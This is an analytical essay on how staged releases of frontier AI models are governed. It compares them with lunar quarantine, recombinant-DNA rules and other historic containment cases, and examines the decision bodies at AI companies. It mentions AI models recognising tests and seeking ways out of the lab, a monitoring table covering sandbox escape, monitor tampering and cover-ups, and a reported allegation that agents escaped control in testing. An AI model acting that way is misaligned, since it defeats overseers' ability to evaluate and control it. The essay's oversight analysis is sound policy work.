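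On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Filters send an older, weaker model any requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and any suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Vetted partners got the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Before the release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but found none. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

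A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. One explanation is that it then accepted less precise safeguards, rather than weaker ones. It said in June that the new filters were deliberately too broad and would block some harmless work. An outsider can't tell whether this is the whole explanation, because Anthropic had not published a threshold that the safeguards had to meet.

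Anthropic could still adjust the model because it ran on servers the company controlled. Within two days, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded some requests. Later, after a US government order, access to both models stopped entirely for a time.

### What has changed since GPT-2

OpenAI set the precedent for this kind of release in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write convincing fake news. It published a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Two researchers from Brown University had already published a replication in August. The Decoder reports that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Some researchers had dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt.

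The evidence of danger is much stronger now than it was for GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* emphasises that OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had a model that was already producing attacks. OpenAI began with weaker versions of GPT-2, but it published the weights of each one, so it could not undo any step. Anthropic gave its partners a very strong model but kept the weights, so it could still withdraw access.

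In both cases the developer gained only limited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Restricted access does the most good if defenders use the time to fix software, so the backlog of unfixed flaws matters more than the number found.

### Why nobody can recall public weights

A developer that regrets publishing weights can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people have already made. A court could order the people it can identify to delete their copies, but one remaining copy is enough to restart distribution.

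Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the model before its weights are published. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on its own servers in late October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from two phases of training but kept general coding skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

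The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports results from Moonshot's internal test of how well its models find and exploit software flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%. The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data should have a longer-lasting effect than teaching the model to refuse, because it leaves less hidden ability for someone to unlock. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models stayed weak on the subject even after substantial retraining on such text, though they could still use information users supplied. Hacking skill is probably harder to remove this way. Anthropic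 attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the frontier includes abilities that other companies offer only to vetted users. A model somewhat below that frontier could still be the strongest one a criminal can use without supervision.

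Hosting a model before publishing its weights gives others a last chance to find problems. Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government testing institutes, found that it performed well below the strongest models at hacking. TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Moonshot went on to publish the weights. The low hacking scores were a reason to go ahead, but the failed safeguards could have been a serious problem in a stronger model. The eleven days between launch and planned publication are enough for a test like this only if the developer is willing to cancel publication over a bad result.

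### Gene-drive mosquitoes and consent

Biologists who hope to fight malaria with gene drives face a similarly permanent last step when they release the mosquitoes. In a population of stable size, each mosquito leaves two surviving offspring on average, and an ordinary gene passes to half of them. If an ordinary modification reduces the number of surviving offspring by 10%, each copy produces 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 new copies, so the modification fades away. A gene drive passes to almost all the offspring. If it reaches 95% of them and causes the same 10% reduction, each copy produces 2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.71 new copies while carriers are rare, so the drive spreads.

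Researchers plan to test gene drives in the laboratory, then in cages, then in a limited field trial, before wider release. In 2018, Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. A later test in larger cages with more natural conditions gave a similar result in under a year. A field trial is much harder to contain, because a gene drive that works may spread beyond the trial area.

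Target Malaria, an international research project, therefore began its field releases with mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019 it released sterile males in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, and found that they survived less well and travelled less far than unmodified males. On 11 August 2025, with the national biosafety agency's authorisation, it released fertile males in another village. These males father mostly sons and also had no gene drive. A week later the authorities sealed the project's mosquito facilities, and on 22 August the government ended all the project's work in the country and ordered its samples destroyed.

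Villagers can't individually opt out of the mosquitoes around them, so Target Malaria had sought the agreement of whole communities as well as official permits. Campaigners in Burkina Faso had long opposed the project. The halt shows that local agreement and a permit may not be enough if the national government withdraws its support. It isn't evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous or that the villagers had changed their minds. The halt also shows that people can use a right to withdraw only while the step is reversible. The government could stop this trial because the modification should die out on its own. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive, the order might have come too late, and they could have spread it into countries that had never agreed to it.

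AI developers face the same problem of consent, since Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's tests. They have mostly not used Target Malaria's best precaution, which was to make the early versions less able to spread. A developer usually uses the same model at every step and changes only who can use it and what it can reach.

### What to monitor at each step

The developer should write down in advance what would make it reverse each step, as it does with tests and their pass marks. Each reversal should move the model back at least one step, and the developer should make a new safety case before trying again.

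| Step | What to monitor | Result that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | Network connections, attempts to leave the sandbox, access to weights and monitors | Any unplanned outside contact or tampering with a monitor: stop the run and lock the weights |
| Staff use | Full agent sessions, use of credentials, changes to research code, data going into new models | A serious action that nobody authorised, or a cover-up: return the model to isolation and check the work it has done |
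| Vetted partners | Account use, work outside the agreed purpose, incidents at partners, the backlog of unfixed flaws | Unauthorised access or a partner that can't control its agents: suspend the accounts, and everyone's access if the cause is shared |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Successful jailbreaks, patterns across many accounts, large-scale copying of answers, harm to outsiders | A repeatable way past the safeguards for severe misuse: disable the affected abilities, or withdraw the model if that fails |
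| Public weights | Modified versions, use in attacks, new abilities that users add | No result can reverse this step: warn defenders, help them repair the weaknesses and hold back the next set of weights |

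## Who decided in earlier cases: moon samples and engineered microbes

A written condition for reversing a release is useful only if somebody can enforce it against people who want to carry on. American institutions faced this problem three times between the 1960s and the 1980s, with rocks from the Moon, bacteria carrying foreign genes, and a microbe sprayed on crops. Each time, they had to decide before anyone knew whether the danger was real. This section compares who could say no, what evidence they wanted, who was left out, and whether the decision held under pressure.

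### Apollo and the microbes that might have been

Most engineers on the Apollo programme expected the Moon to be sterile but had no data to prove it. In 1964 a conference held by the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences called for quarantining returning astronauts for at least three weeks. Officials at the US Public Health Service, which could keep infectious travellers out of the country, told NASA in 1965 that they would refuse entry to astronauts who had walked on the Moon if they came home with only the precautions used on the earlier Gemini flights, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015). NASA then built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, which could hold the crew, the rocks and the spacecraft behind biological barriers.

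In 1966 NASA also set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (the carrying of alien organisms to Earth), chaired by David Sencer, head of what is now the CDC. Six of its eleven members came from NASA, two from the Public Health Service, and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel 2017) points out that the committee had no voting procedure and that NASA regarded it as purely advisory. But *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, W. David Compton's history of the lunar missions, says it had the authority to impose its requirements.

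Both descriptions are partly right. The departments of health, agriculture and the interior had legal powers over disease, livestock and wildlife, and the plan for releasing anything from quarantine included their formal clearance. The committee therefore had considerable power once the astronauts were back. Before a launch, its main option was to recommend a delay.

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination wrote down its conditions for release about two years before the first landing. Under its *Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions*, the crew could leave after about 21 days if they stayed healthy. An astronaut who fell ill could still leave on time if doctors traced the illness to an earthly cause or found it was not infectious. If they could not explain it, the quarantine might continue. Nobody had seen a lunar infection, so the 21 days were a judgement rather than a calculation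 from known incubation periods.

The rocks had to pass biological tests. Staff examined samples under microscopes and tried to grow organisms from them in cultures. They also exposed germ-free mice, Japanese quail, insects, shrimp, oysters, minnows and 33 varieties of plant to lunar material. If nothing grew and nothing fell ill, the committee would recommend release. If something grew, staff had to show that it was a harmless organism from Earth. If an animal or plant was harmed, they would compare the effect with that of sterilised material, because sterilisation would stop a microbe but not a poison. Any unexplained result meant more testing, with no fixed end date. In the meantime, the committee could release sterilised samples or send others to laboratories with suitable barriers.

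These rules specified what evidence would end or extend the quarantine and who had to agree. Few of the AI companies' published policies are as clear on all three. The tests could still have missed an organism that grew slowly or needed unusual conditions. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, thought any alien life would eventually reach Earth, so he wanted the tests to concentrate on infectious organisms.

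### The breaches NASA accepted

The committee's hardest dispute with NASA was over the few minutes after splashdown. It wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule aboard unopened, with the crew inside. NASA refused because the lift could put up to 44,000 pounds of strain on cranes limited to 32,000, and because the cabin would quickly become dangerously hot without ventilation. A filter on the air vent would have cut the airflow by about 83%, and a fan strong enough to compensate would have added roughly 470 pounds to the spacecraft.

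NASA's alternative was to open the capsule at sea, throw in sealed suits for the astronauts, and take them by helicopter to a converted travel trailer on the ship. Vishniac objected that opening the capsule left a large hole in the barrier and made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He suggested that swimmers fit a filter from outside, but NASA considered that too dangerous for them. He described Apollo as "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

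In April 1969, three months before the launch, Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that the committee had considered recommending a delay, as *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts. Instead it asked for a filter on the first mission if fitting one would not delay the flight, and on every later mission regardless. In May it gave final approval to the recovery procedure by telephone. NASA left the filter off the first mission and then refused to fit it on Apollo 12. The committee had accepted a weaker barrier for one urgent flight and could not get the stronger one once the urgency had passed.

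The other barriers leaked too. When the Apollo 11 crew took off their sealed suits, they found salt water inside. In Houston, a glove on a vacuum chamber burst on 31 July and exposed two technicians to the rocks. A leaking steriliser exposed four more people a few days later. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* puts the total of exposed workers at 24. On the next mission, a small cut in another glove sent 11 people into quarantine. Isolating exposed staff was the right response, but it could only help after breaches that somebody noticed.

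The plan also made a deliberate exception for any astronaut who became too ill for the laboratory's doctors to treat. NASA would take him to a hospital regardless of the quarantine rules, so a dangerous lunar infection could itself have ended the confinement.

In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot found that NASA put protecting astronauts from likely risks ahead of protecting society from unlikely ones, while assuring politicians and an anxious public that its safeguards were impermeable.

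NASA's ranking was easier to defend than its assurances. Suppose, using invented figures, that lifting the sealed capsule had a 1% chance of killing all three astronauts, an average loss of 0.03 lives. Opening the hatch instead would cause a greater average loss if it raised the chance of an outbreak that killed ten million people by more than three in a billion. NASA's engineers may have been right that the added risk of an outbreak was even lower, but they had no measurements that could confirm it. They were also weighing the lives of colleagues against those of strangers who had no seat on the committee. Other countries, including those around the Pacific, had no seat on it either.

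### How the lunar quarantine ended

The committee cleared the Apollo 11 crew after about three weeks and the rocks on 12 September 1969. The tests had found no organisms and no harm, although some plants grew better with lunar dust. In January 1970, after two successful missions, the committee agreed to recommend ending the quarantine of crews.

*Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that the Space Science Board disagreed about Apollo 13 because that mission was going to the lunar highlands and the first two landings had sampled only the plains. Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon, and NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14, which was to drill a deep core. After those samples also proved harmless, NASA's acting administrator ended the quarantine on 26 April 1971.

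The Board's objection was sound, since evidence from one kind of terrain was of little use for judging another, and it led to an extension that the committee had not sought. The quarantine formally remained in place, but by then NASA was already weakening it in practice. To get the Apollo 14 crew home faster, NASA flew them off the recovery ship and moved them to a second trailer, which broke the barrier the quarantine was supposed to maintain. Charles Berry, NASA's own medical director in Houston, protested that opening the first trailer would expose the whole ship.

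### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

The next case began when molecular biologists restricted their own work. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA, and have bacteria copy it. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain might carry a toxin or a tumour virus into people.

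In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but researchers generally complied. Complying did them little harm, because the pause was short, covered only some experiments, and applied to their rivals too.

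About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how work could resume. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, they agreed almost unanimously that containment should be an essential part of each experiment's design. They wanted stronger containment for greater suspected hazards and judged some experiments too dangerous to do at all. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it also let the people who wanted to do the research choose which objections the meeting would consider.

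The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned these principles into rules in June 1976. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, describes the meeting's guidelines as the model for the NIH's. The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a maximum-security laboratory, much like today's biosafety levels. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a crippled strain that had passed tests in animals and the environment. At EK2, the foreign DNA was supposed to survive outside the laboratory in no more than one cell in 100 million.

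A researcher could use a less secure laboratory with a more severely crippled strain, or the reverse. For many experiments with primate DNA, for instance, the rules allowed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. The crippled strain was valuable because it still offered protection after a spill. The NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing grants, but the rules did not bind a company using its own money.

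### The citizens of Cambridge

That same summer, Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in an old building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists disagreed publicly about whether this was safe. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held televised hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work. The council later extended the halt while a new citizens' board, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, finished its inquiry.

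The board included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in a hospital, and a businessman who had run a heating-oil company. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and had some of the scientists argue before the board as if in court.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with safeguards beyond those the NIH required. It wanted laboratories to check their bacterial strains for purity and resistance to antibiotics, and to monitor whether the organisms survived in workers' bodies. It also wanted a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council put the main recommendations into law and, unlike the NIH rules, the law covered private companies.

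Some scientists had feared that a lay board would be hostile or unable to follow the evidence. The Cambridge board's report is good evidence against both fears, although one board in a university city may not be typical. The months of delay also secured the consent of people who lived near the laboratories, which Asilomar had not done. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, partly because the law made clear what they were required to do.

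### Relaxing the rules

The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ by accident. It had lived in laboratories for decades and lost many of the traits it would need to colonise people.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested one of the original fears. Working in a P4 laboratory, their team put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus infects mice very easily, but its DNA was far less infectious when the bacteria carried it. Critics pointed out that some forms of the recombinant DNA could still cause infection when injected. The experiment supported lower containment for similar work, but was weaker evidence about other viruses or bacteria.

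A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the requirements for many more. It also opened the national advisory committee to more members of the public and required local committees to include outsiders. After further revisions, most recombinant DNA work needed only modest precautions by 1982. The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition and scientists' wish to avoid legislation also drove the change. These pressures were real, but after years of growing use, the altered organisms had caused no known illness, which suggests that the original rules were stricter than most of the work needed.

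### Ice-minus

The 1976 rules had banned releasing engineered organisms outdoors. The revised rules let the NIH director make exceptions on the advice of the agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and in 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked for one. They worked with *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common leaf bacterium with a protein that helps ice crystals form, so frost damages plants at temperatures they might otherwise survive. The researchers had deleted the gene for the protein and hoped the "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones on potato plants.

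The advisory committee first backed the test by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. Some members worried that information was missing and that the test might affect rainfall, because ice-forming bacteria blown into the air may help produce rain. The director withheld his approval. In April 1983 the committee unanimously supported a revised plan, and he approved it in June.

Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, and several environmental groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the test and barred the NIH from approving similar ones. In February 1985 the appeals court lifted the ban on approving similar tests but kept this one on hold until the NIH had properly assessed its effects. The NIH lost because its records dealt with the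 possible spread of the bacteria in a sentence or two, though neither court found that the bacteria were dangerous.

By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was treating such microbes as pesticides, so companies came under review as well. In November 1985 it permitted a small company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, to spray a similar strain on strawberries in Monterey County, California. The company had kept the location confidential, and when residents learned of it, the county blocked the test. It then emerged that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters without permission. The EPA suspended the permit and fined the company.

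After more tests and a change of site, the company sprayed its strawberries in Brentwood, California, on 24 April 1987, in the first authorised outdoor test of an engineered bacterium. Vandals had torn up many of the plants the night before. The Berkeley researchers planted their treated potatoes five days after the spraying. Monitoring found little spread beyond the plots, and the bacteria reduced frost damage, but no company ever sold the engineered strain.

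The review took four and a half years and found no serious danger. It forced the agencies to write down why the test was safe, and it exposed a company that had broken the rules. A faster process could have done both if the NIH had properly assessed the environmental effects in 1983.

| | Apollo | Recombinant DNA | Ice-minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could say no | Health, agriculture and interior departments after the return; NASA decided on launch | Researchers themselves, then the NIH through its grants, and Cambridge by law | The NIH, the courts, the EPA and local government |
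| Evidence they wanted | 21 healthy days for the crew; tests on animals, plants and cultures | Containment matched to suspected risk, later tests of the bacteria | An environmental assessment and data on survival and spread |
| Who was left out | The public and other countries | Most non-scientists, until Cambridge | Residents near the test sites, at first |
| Did it hold under pressure? | The crew quarantine did, but the barrier at splashdown did not | Yes, until new evidence supported weaker rules | Yes, although one company evaded it |

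### How far the comparison with AI goes

*E. coli* K-12 could not recognise a test, behave well until it was over, or look for a way out of the laboratory. Rowe and Martin could therefore assume that their bacteria would behave much the same way in the next group of mice. Some AI models do recognise tests and look for ways out, so a clean record is weaker evidence about them than it was about K-12.

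The bacterium also stayed the same while scientists studied it. The NIH could relax its rules over six years because research from 1977 still applied to the strain in use in 1982. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a comparable body of research would soon be out of date.

Commercial pressure was weaker too, at least at the start. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Few people therefore lost money by waiting. AI companies have customers, investors and close competitors, which is a good reason to doubt that another Asilomar would restrain them. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the Apollo case, because NASA's deadline overrode the committee's objections even though NASA had no customers.

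The other large difference is that AI models are easier to copy and use. Bacteria multiply easily, but anyone who wanted to use an engineered strain in the 1970s needed a sample, a laboratory and training. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, although running them can be expensive. There is also no software equivalent of an EK2 strain. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but they cannot yet show that only one copy in 100 million would work outside the laboratory.

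Defenders of the comparison reply that the institutional questions are the same whatever is being contained. Someone must be able to refuse release, know what evidence would change that decision, and be protected from people with a deadline. They are right, but this doesn't justify reusing the answers from earlier cases. For instance, the rules for recombinant DNA proved stricter than necessary, but that is no evidence that rules for AI would too.

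The most applicable lesson for AI and augmentation systems is about the timing of a refusal. Sencer's committee first raised the danger of venting the capsule in April 1966, more than three years before the launch, but NASA had still not settled the matter as the launch approached. By then, refusing would have meant delaying the Moon landing. The court that stopped the ice-minus test could enforce a legal duty that applied before the microbes were released, and it had no schedule of its own to meet.

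## Who decides inside an AI company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles Sencer's committee because it can recommend delaying a release but can't require it. The chief executive decides, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can stop the release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different arrangements, but at all three companies the first judges of a model are employees of the company that wants to release it.

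### The path at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and describe its dangerous abilities in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs further study. A second report covers the safeguards. The group can then ask for more tests or recommend deployment, a different kind of deployment, or stronger safeguards.

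The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the group's advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has final say within the group. Leadership might not reappoint a member who opposed too many releases.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. This would give the group a veto, but a weak one while the chief executive still chose its members every year.

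The stronger check is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for safety commitments.

Both states secured the committee's power to halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's board appoints those directors and can remove them.

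It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that it does. The Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, gives the committee the weaker powers of reviewing decisions and demanding information, and lets the full board reverse a decision. The difference matters most when the committee is busy or poorly informed, because the release then goes ahead unless the committee's consent is required.

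A contract between the nonprofit and the company should settle the point. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a campaign that opposed the restructuring, called on OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and explain what it counts as a safety and security decision.

The rule that directors must ignore profit is also hard to enforce. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed. A director who wants to release a profitable model can therefore give a reason based on the mission, and outsiders cannot tell whether the director was motivated by the mission or by profit.

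The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But Not For Private Gain notes that Kolter's account leaves out when and why the committee acted. A company has little reason to resist a short delay, so an open-ended refusal would be a harder test of the committee's power.

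The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, all but one member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and it had not yet named one. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

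### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy has given the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make sure the company follows the policy. Under the 2025 version, they decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in 2024. He knows the technology well, but he is also a shareholder and a colleague of the chief executive.

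Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a say in how it is run. The trustees choose their own successors and gained, in stages, the power to elect a majority of the board. They can't block a particular release. They could elect directors who would, but that is a slow way to stop a model that is about to be released. The 2023 arrangements also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

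Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company can externally deploy a model that has reached a critical capability level only after the appropriate internal council has found the safety case adequate. But Google chooses the council's members. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure before Google ended the talks in 2021.

| Body | What it can do about a release | Who appoints it |
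|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | OpenAI's leadership, for a year at a time |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Approve or refuse | The company's board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Block, and possibly approve | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve together | The board appoints the chief executive; the officer is an employee |
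| Anthropic's board | Overrule the chief executive | The Trust and the shareholders |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Give its views and change the board | Its own trustees |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve or refuse the safety case | Google |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of protection. The first is the company's own controls on its models, and the second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work. The third is an outside auditor, and the fourth is an independent committee of the board. Banks have long used a similar arrangement, in which risk managers check the traders and auditors check the risk managers.

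Like containment barriers, these layers can fail together. If the auditor and the committee see only what the internal team passes on, they will miss whatever it missed. An auditor must therefore be able to search the company's records and question its staff directly.

The accord has no legal force. A signatory that dropped its auditor would break a promise to the White House, but the accord gives no agency power to fine it or stop its next release. The accord can still put pressure on companies. OpenAI presented the outside assessments it announced in November as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

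### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company for a time, using its internal systems and talking to its staff. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR was already working on its 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was much shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

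On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies how they work internally.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview, and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
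| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

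Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Under a stricter rule for interviews, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

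Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI sees the report first and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

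That last restriction matters because the public has no other way to examine those models, whereas customers and independent researchers can test a released model themselves. Sending the full report to the committee is a sensible safeguard because it gives the evidence to people who can halt a release, but outsiders won't know what the committee read or whether it acted.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

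OpenAI has not yet given anyone the access that Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had written that access to code and infrastructure should ideally be like that of an employee studying similar questions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. But if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something worrying to report might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

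Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. Mowshowitz reports that they had been closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI said it dismissed them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give current employees another reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

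OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

Some of the limits are reasonable. A thief could reach a model's weights through an assessor's laptop, so OpenAI has good reason to screen the people it lets in. It also has a fair case for asking for time to fix problems before publication, one of the principles that *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days for this. The limit on interviews is much harder to defend, because an assessor who can speak freely only to people the company has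 chosen is less likely to hear about problems the company has overlooked or would prefer to hide.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects as useful work that OpenAI didn't have to do. His most important objection is that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which someone deciding whether to trust a release would want to know first.

### A judge with a stake in the verdict

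An AI company earns money from releasing a model, holds most of the evidence about its danger and sets the threshold the model must meet. Even honest staff can lean towards release, because they must repeatedly make close decisions with incomplete evidence. Delay clearly hurts the company, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside it.

Astra illustrates the problem with thresholds. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. Instead, as Not For Private Gain points out, it declared Astra Critical while the April 2025 version was still in force. The company therefore worked out the safeguards when it already had a valuable model that needed them. Nobody can now check whether it would have chosen the same ones a year earlier.

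OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't change the decision path. OpenAI's executives and its advisory group can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require the committee's approval.

California sued both OpenAI and its nonprofit in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena power had trouble getting records that an outside assessor could only request.

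### If a rival releases first

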